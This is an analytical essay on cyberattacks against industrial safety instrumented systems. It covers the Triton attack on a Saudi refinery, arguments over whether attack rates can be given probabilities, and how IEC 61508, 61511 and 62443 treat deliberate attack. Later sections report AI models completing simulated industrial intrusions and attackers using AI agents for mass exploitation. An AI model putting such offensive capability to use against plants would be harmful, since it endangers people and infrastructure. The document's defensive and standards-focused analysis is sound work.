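The attackers seem to have wanted more than to stop production. Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems* reports FireEye's observation that they already had access to the control system and could have shut the plant down from there. A commentary published by SANS, a security training organisation, uses the same reasoning to argue that the attackers wanted to prevent a trip, and asks where the matching attack on the control system is, which it calls Triton's "twin".

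ICS-CERT explains why there might be one. A safety system doesn't run the process, so corrupting it does no harm while the process is working correctly. The SANS commentary acknowledges that an attacker might instead disable the trip and wait for an accidental demand, but the wait could be long. In the reactor example, where a runaway starts every ten years and the operator stops nine in ten, the trip faces a demand only once a century. A refinery has many more safety functions than one reactor, so its first demand would come sooner. But an attacker who wanted damage at a chosen time would still need to cause the dangerous condition.

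CISA considers it "very likely" that somebody developed a component to attack a control system in tandem with Triton, but says none has come to light. The only physical evidence is a weak hint, a file in the malware of error-checking routines that Triton did not need, some of them for other industrial equipment. CISA says the file could, in the worst case, point to a second part of the attack, but that it has no hard evidence of this. Krotofil says investigators also never found the code that would have done the damage on the safety controllers.

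Dragos, writing in 2017 without access to all the files, thought that attacks on safety systems were generally more likely to aim at a shutdown than at physical damage. Causing damage takes detailed knowledge of the process, probably more than an intruder can gather over a network, and other safeguards such as relief valves may still work. These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that the attackers were ready to cause an explosion in August 2017, but a weaker reason to doubt that they were working towards one.

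The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the attackers designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally. The charges, unsealed in March 2022, name Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. FireEye's *TRITON Attribution* (2018) had already linked the intrusion to that institute with high confidence, and the US Treasury sanctioned the institute in 2020. An indictment is only an allegation, and this one does not explain why a Russian institute would attack a Saudi refinery when relations between the two countries were improving. Some observers told E&E News that the attackers may have used the plant for practice.

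### One case, and what came after

FireEye reported in 2019 that it had found the same group inside a second critical infrastructure facility. According to the Department of Justice, the conspirators also researched similar refineries in the United States between February and July 2018, and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them. In March 2022 the FBI said that the institute was still targeting the energy industry. None of these reports describes a second plant where intruders altered the safety controllers. The latest is from 2022, so they don't cover any attack confirmed between then and late 2026.

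A single confirmed case proves that intruders can get from the internet to the program of a certified safety controller, but it isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks happen. It also doesn't show how a better-run plant would have fared, because this one had left its controllers in "program" mode and their cabinets unlocked. Investigators found Triton because it malfunctioned, and only after the second shutdown. StJohn-Green and Wetherill note that victims have little reason to publicise such attacks and may not detect them at all. If another plant's controllers contained a version that didn't malfunction, the plant would run normally and its owners would count those hours as evidence of reliability.

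## Whether an attack can be given a probability

Only one attack on safety controllers has been publicly confirmed, so nobody can calculate an attack rate the way engineers calculate a sensor's failure rate. Some engineers see this as a shortage of data and would treat it like any other uncertainty. Others think an attack rate would not mean the same thing as a failure rate, however much data there was.

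The steady-rate premise asks for more than a probability. Let a be the number of serious attempts a plant faces per year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. Successful attacks then arrive at a rate of a × s. If both can change over time, and attacks arrive independently of one another, the chance of at least one success by time t is:

P = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ a(u) s(u) du)

When the product is a constant L, this becomes the 1 − e^(−Lt) of the ordinary calculation. Treating the product as constant is accurate enough for random hardware failures. For an attack, however, a depends on who wants to harm the plant, and s depends on what they have found out about it. An engineer can therefore believe that attacks have probabilities and still doubt that last year's rate will apply next year.

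### The case for probability

Littlewood and Strigini compare the objection to one from the 1980s, when people argued that software failures were systematic and so couldn't be given probabilities. "Systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure. The owner of a faulty program still doesn't know when the conditions that make it fail will occur, and so sees failures at unpredictable times.

They say the same of the word "deliberate". The attacker has a plan but is unsure about the system, and even an owner who knows the system well is unsure about the attacker. To the owner, the date of the next successful intrusion is as uncertain as the date of the next sensor failure. Since the intrusion may be a one-off event, its probability has to be a strength of belief, which is the Bayesian reading of probability, rather than a long-run frequency.

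A rough belief about the likelihood of attack can be enough to settle a design question. In the earlier formula for a trip that faces both accidents and prepared attacks, q is the share of demands that an attacker creates after disabling the trip. Suppose the reactor's owner can afford either better hardware, which cuts the PFD from 0.0044 to 0.00005, or better security, which halves q. Security is the better purchase whenever q is above about 0.009, or one demand in 115, so an owner who thinks q is between 2 and 50 per cent doesn't need a narrower estimate. Littlewood and Strigini consider conclusions like this, which hold over a wide range of inputs, the main strength of probabilistic methods. They add that hardware reliability predictions are often only educated guesses too.

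They also argue that somebody who refuses to use probabilities will still have to declare a system "sufficiently secure", and that it is hard to define "sufficiently" without some idea of how likely a break-in is. Writing the numbers down at least lets other people challenge them.

Littlewood and Strigini think vandalism by large crowds leaves enough data to extrapolate from, but they concede that extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. (Triton was such an attack, if the US indictment is right.) They also accept that intrusions follow a different pattern once somebody has found a hole, because intruders may use it intensively until the owner closes it. Their argument justifies the owner in assigning a probability to an attack, but it doesn't supply a value for L or a reason to keep L constant.

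### Ladkin's five levels

In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin objects that engineers are not competent to estimate the probability of an attack. Until someone has an exploit, meaning a working way to use a flaw to cause a hazard, the only danger from the flaw is that the system will enter the bad state by itself. Engineers can try to estimate how often that will happen. Once an exploit exists, the danger depends on whether somebody has the motive and the access to use it. Ladkin asks how an engineer would calculate the probability that this person has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something.

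Ladkin therefore replaces the probability with five levels. The examples here apply them to the reactor.

| Level | State of the flaw | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody knows of it | The controller has an unnoticed flaw in how it accepts new programs |
| 2 | Somebody knows of it, but no exploit exists | A researcher has noticed the flaw |
| 3 | An exploit exists | Somebody has written code that uses it to raise the trip limit |
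| 4 | There is a way to get the exploit into this system | An intruder can reach the engineering workstation |
| 5 | The exploit is installed | The altered program is in the controller |

Some attacks stop at level 3 because they do not require the attacker to install anything. For instance, an attacker who floods a controller with network traffic misuses a service the controller already offers.

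A flaw's security risk then combines the level the flaw has reached with the severity of the hazard it could cause. Ladkin also records whether the attack works from outside or requires a change inside the system, and whether a person has to trigger it or it runs by itself. Ladkin calls this kind of risk "possibilistic" because it depends on what an attacker could do with the means available, not on how likely anyone is to do it.

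The levels fit the Triton case well. The Saudi plant's controllers reached level 5 in 2017, and staff could have kept them at level 3 by turning a key. Neither judgement requires estimating a foreign government's intentions. Knowing the level also helps staff decide whether to patch the flaw, close the route into the plant or look for code already there.

The levels can't be used in the LOPA multiplication. A company that tolerates one burst vessel in 100,000 years can't tell from "level 3, severe" whether it has met its target or how much to spend. The level is also uncertain, since an owner can't know whether a stranger has written an exploit and kept it secret. Ladkin allows that engineers might estimate the number of undiscovered flaws in a system as they estimate undiscovered bugs. But an owner who says a flaw is "probably still at level 2" is already expressing a degree of belief.

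### Odds that a regulator can approve

Jens Braband, who works on railway signalling at Siemens, separates business risk from safety risk in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017). A company deciding how to spend its own money can act on its best guess. In safety, other people's lives are at stake and an authority has to accept the assessment, so subjective probabilities are hard to use. If one expert puts the chance of an attack at one in 100 and another at one in 10,000, the authority has no failure records to help it choose between them.

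Braband's two further reasons are that targeted attacks don't occur randomly and that past experience is a poor guide, because the threat can change suddenly when a new flaw becomes known. Littlewood and Strigini can answer the first, since even a carefully planned attack is unpredictable to the victim. They have no such answer to the second, and they describe the same sudden change themselves.

Dressing up a guess as arithmetic makes matters worse, as Braband shows with a draft of IEC 62443-3-2, part of the main series of standards on industrial security. The draft scored likelihood from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and multiplied the two scores to get a risk R. It took 4 as tolerable, without giving a reason, and set the required security level at:

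level = the whole-number part of (R/4 − 1/4), up to a maximum of 4

A "possible" attack with "moderate" impact scores 3 × 3 = 9 and needs level 2, while a "likely" attack with "minor" impact scores 4 × 2 = 8 and needs only level 1. But the scores only rank the categories, so any other increasing numbers would be equally valid. With 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 in place of 1 to 5, the first attack still scores 9 but the second scores 12, reversing the ranking. LOPA avoids this problem because it multiplies actual frequencies and probabilities. The draft failed its vote. Braband concludes that calculating risk reduction factors for security, as engineers do for safety, seems to be a fallacy.

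Braband would have the railway operator and the safety authority decide what kind of attacker the system must withstand, which is the idea behind the security levels of IEC 62443. This lets officials make the judgement openly. Likelihood still plays a part, because Braband checks the chosen level against a conventional risk matrix, which has the likelihood of each attack as one of its axes.

Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard raised another difficulty, which better estimates wouldn't solve. In *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to the safety engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2015) agreed with Ladkin that engineers can trace the consequences of an event in the same way whether it is accidental or deliberate. But a conventional safety analysis starts from a fairly fixed list of causes, such as equipment faults and loss of power, whereas people keep inventing new attacks on the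 same system. An analyst can add unknown attacks to the list but has no record from which to estimate their frequency.

### Leaving out the motive

A middle course is to estimate only s, not a. An engineer can estimate how much effort an attack would take, as Gashi and colleagues did when they counted attempts at finding encryption keys. Or the engineer can assume that somebody tries and estimate the chance of success, as Tantawy and colleagues did in their cyber version of LOPA. Neither figure requires knowing an attacker's personal motives. Better still, a company can test both by hiring people to attack a copy of the system.

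Tests on AI models show how quickly such results can go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can complete long attacks by themselves on practice networks, including Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of the model, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, couldn't complete Cooling Tower. A later version did so in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The networks were also small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Even so, the measured chance of success given an attempt rose from zero to 30 per cent on an unchanged target.

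The effort an attack requires also changes over time. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need for them, and tracks the length of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year, and two later models did better than either trend predicted. If a plant's safety depends on an attack needing weeks of scarce expert labour, that protection is weakening. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz notes that AI also strengthens defence, but that the costs may favour attackers.

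An estimate of how much effort an attack would take, or how likely it is to succeed, needs a date and a description of the attacker's tools. Other people can then check the estimate, which they cannot do with an estimate of motive.

### Exploit scores in a reliability diagram

*An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (Miranda, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and puts attack probabilities directly into a reliability calculation. It examines a Siemens reference design for water treatment plants. Its program matches each device to its published flaws, works out what access an intruder needs to exploit each flaw and what access they gain by doing so, and then traces every route from one device to another.

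To put numbers on the routes, they use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). This public service gives every published flaw a score, updated daily, for the chance that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days. They enter the scores in a reliability block diagram, which engineers normally use to work out whether a system survives the failure of its parts. The attacker has to exploit every flaw along a path, so the scores on a path multiply. Any one path is enough, so the target is safe only if all of them fail:

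P(path) = product of the scores along the path

P(target) = 1 − product over all paths of (1 − P(path))

| Device | Paths to it | Estimated chance of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Three network gateways | 15 each | above 0.9999 |
| Energy management software | 13 | 0.988 |
| Two process controllers | 15 each | 0.81 |
| Communications module | 15 | 0.28 |
| Two network switches | 15 each | 0.095 |
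| Two network management hosts | 13 each | 0.017 |
| Anomaly detection server | 1 | 0.000000 |

An EPSS score estimates the chance that anybody will exploit a flaw anywhere, and a particular plant can go untouched while attackers use the same flaw on a thousand other sites. The calculation also treats every other device on the network as a possible starting point, so it assumes that the intruder is already inside. The 81 per cent in the third row is therefore not the chance that an intruder will take over a plant's controllers. If it were, water works built to this design would be losing their controllers most months.

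The formula also wrongly treats the 15 paths to the communications module as independent. Every path ends with the same flaw in the module itself, which has a score of 0.041. If nobody exploits that flaw, all 15 paths fail, so the chance of reaching the module can't exceed 0.041. The published figure is 0.28, nearly seven times as high. The energy management software has the same problem. Its own flaw scores 0.33, and a dozen independent chances of 0.33 combine to 0.99, close to the published figure. The beta factor corrects this error for redundant channels, where ignoring the shared cause makes a plant look too safe rather than too vulnerable.

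The zero in the last row shouldn't be taken literally either. Because 2,726 of the published flaws matched none of its rules, the program found no known exploit with a useful effect for them and counted them as harmless. It can't count flaws that nobody has published. On the other hand, it can overstate the risk because it ignores whether a plant has installed the fixes. Miranda and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that industrial sites often patch late.

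The study's most useful findings don't depend on the scores. In the simulation, one badly configured firewall let the intruder pass from the outer zones to the controllers, and removing the flaw from the outermost firewall left no route in from outside. Those results support Littlewood and Strigini's view that a model can guide a design without accurate inputs, but they don't make 0.81 a number that an engineer could multiply by a PFD.

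The scores date from 27 October 2025. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts targeting Siemens S7 controllers in water, energy and other sectors, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports. Both process controllers in the table are S7 models.

### How long a clean record would have to be

Suppose the reactor's owner relaxes the target to one burst vessel in 10,000 years. Accidental bursts, at one in 230,000 years, use only about 4 per cent of that allowance. At worst, the prepared attack described earlier bursts the vessel every time, so successful attacks on this plant must be rarer than one in 10,000 years. If serious attempts come once in ten years, the defences have to stop 999 in every 1,000. If the relief valve still saves the vessel nine times in ten, the limit rises to one successful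 attack in 1,000 years, and the defences have to stop 99 in 100.

No single plant could show from its own history that successful attacks are as rare as one in 10,000 per year, but a fleet might. With no successful attacks in T plant-years, the highest rate consistent with the record is about 1.2/T per year at the 70 per cent confidence that IEC 61511 requires for failure data. Showing this therefore takes about 12,000 plant-years without a successful attack, or a thousand plants for twelve years. At 95 per cent confidence it takes 30,000 plant-years. A single successful attack would double the 70 per cent figure to about 24,000.

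The calculation for a thousand plants over twelve years treats each plant-year as a separate trial. But if all the plants use the same controller, someone who finds a flaw in it could attack the whole fleet. Twelve years without an attack are then twelve years of evidence about such discoveries, and at the same confidence they rule out only a rate above one in ten years. The same record can therefore support a limit of one in 10,000 years or one in ten, depending on an assumption about attackers that can't be tested against the record.

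A changing attack rate weakens the record in a similar way. If the plants are separate but the rate has doubled every year, nearly all of the exposure is recent, so the twelve years count as only about 1.4 years at today's rate. The record then supports a rate of roughly one attack in 1,200 years, and only one in 600 after another doubling.

Some attacks also go unnoticed. If staff would detect only half of successful intrusions, the fleet needs twice as many clean years to support the same claim. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its count of zero-days exploited in 2025 (flaws that attackers used before a fix was available) may change as researchers discover past incidents. A clean fleet record can therefore rule out frequent, noticeable attacks, but it can't establish a rate of one in 10,000 years.

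### Have past rates predicted later ones?

AI was changing how people find and exploit software flaws in 2025 and 2026, so those years test whether past rates of exploitation predict later ones. Rapid7, which sells security services, reports in its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) that the number of serious, newly disclosed flaws with confirmed exploitation was 7 in 2022, 71 in 2024 and 146 in 2025. Engineers would investigate a part whose failures doubled like that. If they had taken the 2024 figure as a steady rate, they would have expected about 71 in 2025, give or take 17 for chance.

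Discovery has accelerated more sharply. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026. This was more than three and a half times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected companies access to secure their own software.

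It is less clear how much of this was due to the model. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build an exploit for a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. The review couldn't separate the model's skill at finding flaws from the money behind it, since Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already searched, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. So the number of flaws found in a month depends on budgets as well as ability, both of which change.

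Attackers haven't kept up with the growth in disclosed flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That number was equal to 1.4 per cent of the number of flaws published in the period, down from 1.9 per cent a year earlier. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, about the usual proportion. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the number exploited within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200, although the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. These figures are the best evidence against alarm, and they suggest that defenders have so far gained more from AI than attackers have. They still don't support assuming a steady rate, because each series would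 give an engineer a different forecast.

Braband's point about publication has since become stronger. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, before the fix was public. In Ladkin's terms, the step from level 2 to level 3 can now be very short. Fixes also give attackers information. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has uncovered an AI tool that attackers designed for this purpose. This is a problem for plants that can install a patch only during a yearly shutdown.

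AI isn't the only cause of the change. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws on average about seven days before a patch came out. Yet Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and it attributes the vast majority of intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. In May 2026 Google reported its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop.

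Attacks also come in bursts, which violates the assumptions that they arrive independently and at a steady rate. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes a campaign that began at the end of August. One person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program with two recently disclosed flaws. The agents compromised eleven organisations within 26 seconds, and the security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. Before that week, the program's users could have pooled their years without a compromise and estimated a low attack rate.

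None of these figures counts attacks on shutdown systems. The closest comes from a SANS survey in which a third of organisations with industrial control systems reported an incident, after the largest one-year rise SANS has recorded (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). Most such incidents presumably never reach a safety controller. Safety controllers also stay in service long enough for an estimate of the attack rate to go out of date. The Saudi plant had run its Triconex controllers for ten years when Triton arrived, so even a careful estimate made at installation would have been ten years old by then.

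## What the standards require against deliberate attack

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 both require engineers to consider deliberate attack, but they deal with it outside the failure calculation. No dependable attack rate was available when the standards were written.

### The clauses

IEC 61508:2010 addresses deliberate attack at one early step, when engineers identify hazards. Ladkin's *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* goes through the relevant clauses one by one. Engineers must consider all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action" (clause 7.4.2.3). If they judge an attack reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse the threats and then the vulnerabilities, so that they can specify security requirements. This analysis is only a recommendation, because the standard words it with "should" and reserves "shall" for requirements. A company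 can therefore judge an attack reasonably foreseeable, skip the further analysis and still conform.

The rest of IEC 61508:2010 adds little about security. The standard's scope excludes security policies and any security services that a safety system may need. The part on hardware doesn't mention security. The part on software requires a component's safety manual to describe any security measures the supplier has taken, so a supplier who has taken none doesn't have to describe any.

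IEC 61511 is stricter. Marszal of Kenexis recalls that its 2003 edition had no separate step for deliberate attacks, but clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment of the SIS. The assessors must list the devices covered, including anything connected to the SIS, and describe the threats, the possible consequences and how likely these are. They must consider every phase from design to maintenance, decide whether the plant needs more risk reduction, and record the measures taken. Clause 11.2.12 requires a design with "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks".

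Other clauses are more concrete. The interface engineers use to maintain the SIS must have access protection for anything that changes the program, the voting or a bypass. Staff may switch write access on and off only through a documented process with safeguards such as authentication. They may not force an input or output to a chosen value while the SIS is in service unless procedures and access controls cover it, and any forcing must be announced or set off an alarm. The Saudi plant left its controllers open to program changes day after day, which it could hardly have done if it had followed the rule on write access.

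The guidance in the second part of IEC 61511 includes a worked example in which a plant labels its safety devices in a distinctive colour and locks them in separate cabinets. Access requires written approval. Engineers scan for viruses, use software that records who changed the program and when, and connect neither the SIS nor the control system to the internet or a phone line.

### Why the PFD stays the same

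None of this affects the failure calculation. Suppose the reactor's owner carries out the assessment, finds that an intruder could reprogram the trip from the office network, and installs a firewall. The PFD is 0.0044 with or without the firewall, because LT/2 contains only a failure rate and a test interval, and nothing in clause 8.2.4 changes either of them.

The clause's request for likelihoods and "additional risk reduction" resembles LOPA, but in practice the likelihoods are of a different kind. In *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, the consultants Cusimano and Gale (2018) set out a way to meet the clause item by item. They wrote the guide because IEC 61511 refers readers to three documents that run to 479 pages without concise instructions.

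Cusimano and Gale's method centres on a workshop. A team takes an accident from the plant's ordinary hazard analysis, preferably one that a control failure can start or that the SIS should prevent. It then works out who could cause that accident on purpose and which weakness they would use. The team scores severity on the scale the plant already uses for accidents. It has no database of past attack frequencies, so it judges likelihood mainly by ranking the threats against one another. The workshop produces a useful prioritised list of repairs, but the entries are not frequencies that could be multiplied by 0.0044. Cusimano and Gale also warn that a SIL rating doesn't make a system immune to attack.

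The standards could also bring attacks into the SIL without assigning them a probability, as they already do for mistakes. CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of IEC 61508, lets a company claim the target failure probability for a function if it meets all the standard's requirements, including the rules against systematic failures. The same approach could work for attacks if IEC 61508 had rules against them that became stricter with each SIL. It has almost none, so a controller can meet every requirement for SIL 3 without anyone having tried to break into it.

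### Do the clauses suffice?

Ladkin argues that the standards don't protect against deliberate attack, and tests them against weaknesses that the London think tank Chatham House found at nuclear power plants in 2015. Operators had charged their phones from control-room computers, networks had undocumented internet connections, and devices still had their factory passwords. In 1992, a maintenance contractor's infected computer had loaded malware into a plant over a private network link, and the measures taken to secure the link helped the malware get through.

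According to Ladkin, the clauses are not enough to eliminate any of these weaknesses, though the detailed check is "left to the reader as an exercise". IEC 61508 requires no specific protective action. IEC 61511 requires access control but doesn't settle who should have access. Even the security guards who already protect the plant may not be a safe choice. They patrol in pairs so that each can watch the other, but a guard can't necessarily tell what a colleague at a keyboard is doing.

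For IEC 61511, "any" seems too strong. Assessors who properly did the work clause 8.2.4 requires would probably notice the charging phones and the factory passwords, and clause 11.2.12 would then require the plant to address them. But the result depends on how hard the assessors look. If they missed the phones, the plant could still produce the same set of documents. An auditor has no figure to check "the necessary resilience" against, as there is with a PFD of 0.005.

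The clause also requires an assessment of the vulnerabilities of the SIS. On a literal reading, that leaves out an intruder who never touches the SIS and only makes the reactor run away more often, although this alone can raise the accident rate two hundredfold, as in the earlier example. A note in the standard allows the company to include the assessment in a wider one covering all the plant's automation, and a careful company would do so.

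### Security levels

The safety standards refer readers to IEC 62443 for help with the assessment. Its users divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. They give each zone and conduit a security level (SL) according to the attacker it must withstand. Braband summarises the levels as follows.

| Level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
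|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or unintended violation | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Simple | Low | General | Low |
| SL 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| SL 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

A zone can have a different security level for each of the standard's seven groups of requirements: identifying and authenticating users, controlling what they may do, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability of resources. Levels run from 0, meaning no requirement, to 4. The company sets a target level, compares it with the levels the design can provide and the finished system achieves, and makes up any shortfall with physical or organisational measures.

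Braband describes a German guideline for railway signalling that reduces the combinations to four. Analysts score the attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and look up a level in a table. An attacker with extended resources always gets level 4, because money can buy skill, while an expert with few resources gets level 3. The level then drops by one if the attacker would have to come to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if it could do only limited harm. Confidentiality and availability stay at level 1 because they matter little to railway safety, and the other five groups share the level from the table.

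Choosing a level still takes a lot of judgement, as the Triton case shows. If the US indictment is right, the attackers worked for a state institute and attacked from abroad, which points to level 4. But investigators eventually traced them and named a suspect. A literal reading of the guideline would then lower the level to 3, even though the indictment came in 2022, too late to protect the refinery attacked in 2017.

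### Why a SIL doesn't convert into an SL

Braband finds no simple match between SILs and SLs, although both scales have four working levels. This follows from how they are defined. A SIL corresponds to a range of failure probabilities for one safety function, such as closing the inlet at 10 bar, while an SL corresponds to a kind of attacker and applies to a zone that may contain dozens of functions. Fitting better valves to the reactor may raise the trip to SIL 3 without making it any harder to reprogram. Stronger authentication on the engineering workstation could raise the SL but would not change the PFD.

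The SL and SIL scales overlap at the bottom. Braband (2016), in *What's Security Level got to do with Safety Integrity Level?*, asked which SL a SIL can cover. The later paper on railway automation compares the 41 requirements for SL 1 with railway safety practice. Safety standards directly cover more than half of them, and signalling systems usually meet about another quarter through good practice. This is expected because SL 1 concerns casual or unintended violations, and safety engineers already plan for operator error.

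Safety cases don't usually address the remaining quarter of the requirements, which mostly concern keeping a system available when somebody floods it with traffic, or tracing who did what. Braband proposes adding all 41 requirements to the specification of every safety-related signalling system, which would make a separate SL 1 certificate unnecessary. Even in railways, whose approval rules are strict, a safety certificate covers most of the lowest security level but gives no evidence of protection against deliberate attack, which SL 2 and above address.

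The rejected draft of IEC 62443-3-2 tried to connect the two scales. It divided a risk score by a tolerable score of 4 and called the result a "cyber security risk reduction factor", echoing the factor that defines a SIL. The scores were only ranks, so multiplying them could reverse the order of two threats, as described earlier. A major accident with a remote likelihood scores 4 × 1 = 4, for which the required level is 0. Braband objects that level 0 makes no sense for a safety system, which must at least withstand human error. The draft also produced a single level, whereas the rest of the series needs seven. It used the level to mean an amount of risk reduction, although elsewhere in the series it means a type of attacker, and did not explain how the two were related.

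Cusimano and Gale reported in 2018 that the IEC and the International Society of Automation (ISA), its American partner on these standards, had both approved a later draft of the same part. They list its steps as dividing the system into zones and conduits, assessing the risk to each and setting a target SL.

### Safety inside a protected environment

IEC TR 63069 gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. The European edition, CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020), defines a "security environment" as an "area of consideration where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Security specialists are responsible for making that true. Safety engineers can then analyse random and systematic failures inside the protected area much as they did before intruders were a concern.

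Separating safety from security has practical advantages. The two professions define risk differently. In the definitions that CENELEC sets side by side, a safety engineer's risk combines the probability and severity of harm, while a security specialist's is the chance that a given threat exploits a given weakness and causes a given loss. Braband, who wants to keep safety and security certification as separate as possible, notes that railway contracts usually require support for over 25 years, while the discovery of one flaw can change a security assessment overnight. If every new flaw reopened the safety case, signalling systems would not stay approved for long.

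Everyone involved can end up assuming that the environment is secure without anyone checking it. OPC UA is a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial machines, and OPC UA Safety extends it to messages that safety functions depend on. The OPC Foundation states in the extension that the final application needs an appropriate security environment and a threat analysis under IEC 62443, but the extension itself includes no measures against attack. Compliance tests also leave out security, on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms "already provide adequate security", so a product can pass every test even if that assumption is false.

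Safety protocols protect messages against accidents but, like the simple signatures in the Byzantine generals problem, do little to stop a forger. A 32-bit checksum, for example, is a number that the receiver recalculates to see whether a message has changed. A message scrambled by random interference will match its checksum about once in four billion times. An engineer can include that figure in the PFD, but it doesn't apply to a forger who knows the method and can calculate the right checksum every time.

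IEC 61508 defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions "under all the stated conditions". If a working security environment is one of those conditions, an intrusion takes the plant outside what the SIL certificate covers. The intrusion doesn't prove the certificate wrong, but the certificate then gives no assurance that people near the reactor are protected.

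The claim depends heavily on this condition, as the earlier formula for prepared attacks shows. In that formula, q is the share of demands that an attacker creates after disabling the trip. With a PFD of 0.0044, the single-channel trip stays within SIL 2 as long as q is below about one in 180. The 1oo2 pair, with a PFD of 0.00024, stays within SIL 3 only if q is below about one in 1,300. Hardware with a PFD of 0.00005 stays within SIL 4 only if q is below one in 20,000. A higher SIL therefore requires an environment closer to perfectly secure, but no security level specifies a value of q that an engineer could compare with these limits.

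BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from Britain's national standards body, argues against common assumptions. One is that the security boundary is perfect. Every system built on software relies on suppliers and other systems outside its owner's control, so trouble can come through something the owner trusts. Another is that safety and security teams can each assume the other's work is perfect, a habit BSI attributes to teams working in isolation.

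BSI's most serious objection is that a safety system's assurance holds only while the system stays as it was when assessed, but software needs updates to remain secure. The usual solution is to freeze the safety system and put an adaptive security shield around it. According to BSI, this model "cannot be effectively realized", because security also imposes requirements on the design of the safety system itself. In the Triton case, for example, Schneider Electric could remove the flaw only by changing the controller, and four years later the FBI was still warning about plants with the old version.

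BSI also advises responders to treat an attack as a possible cause from the start, alongside fault and failure. That advice would have helped after the first Saudi shutdown, when specialists looked for a broken part and found nothing.

### Revisions up to late 2026

The third edition of IEC 61508 will continue to leave security measures to other standards. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) gives the scope of the text on which voting closed in November. Under that scope, the series contains no binding requirements on malevolent action apart from the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to IEC 62443 and IEC TR 63069. The 2025 draft described protective measures as "essential" in every relevant phase once an assessment has found a reasonably foreseeable threat, but left the measures to other documents. The new second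 part does add requirements on diagnostics and common-cause failures, according to IEC.

This choice was deliberate, and some people opposed it. In *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, Ladkin (2022) told the safety engineers' mailing list that the draft had "essentially completely left out" cybersecurity. Ladkin had cut back work on the standard over the issue in December 2019. Ladkin blamed company politics, since every large firm is worried about liability, and many engineers' unfamiliarity with computer security. Ladkin also recalled a senior safety engineer at a very large company saying that nobody could do anything effective about Triton, and called this a misled mindset. Ladkin's description of the text has held up well, but the explanation of motives deserves some caution because Ladkin was on the losing side of the argument.

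Ladkin was equally critical of IEC TR 63069, calling it "awful", and objected to a proposal to turn it from guidance into a binding specification with few changes. As of 2026, the document, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC, 2019), remains a technical report in its first edition. The committee undertook to leave it unchanged until its stability date of 2026. A CENELEC review ended in February 2026 with a decision to confirm the European version.

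IEC 61511 hasn't changed either, though its catalogue entry could mislead a buyer. IEC published a pack titled "IEC 61511:2026" in February 2026, but it contains the existing parts, dated 2016 to 2020. The wording of clauses 8.2.4 and 11.2.12 is therefore the same as it was before Triton.

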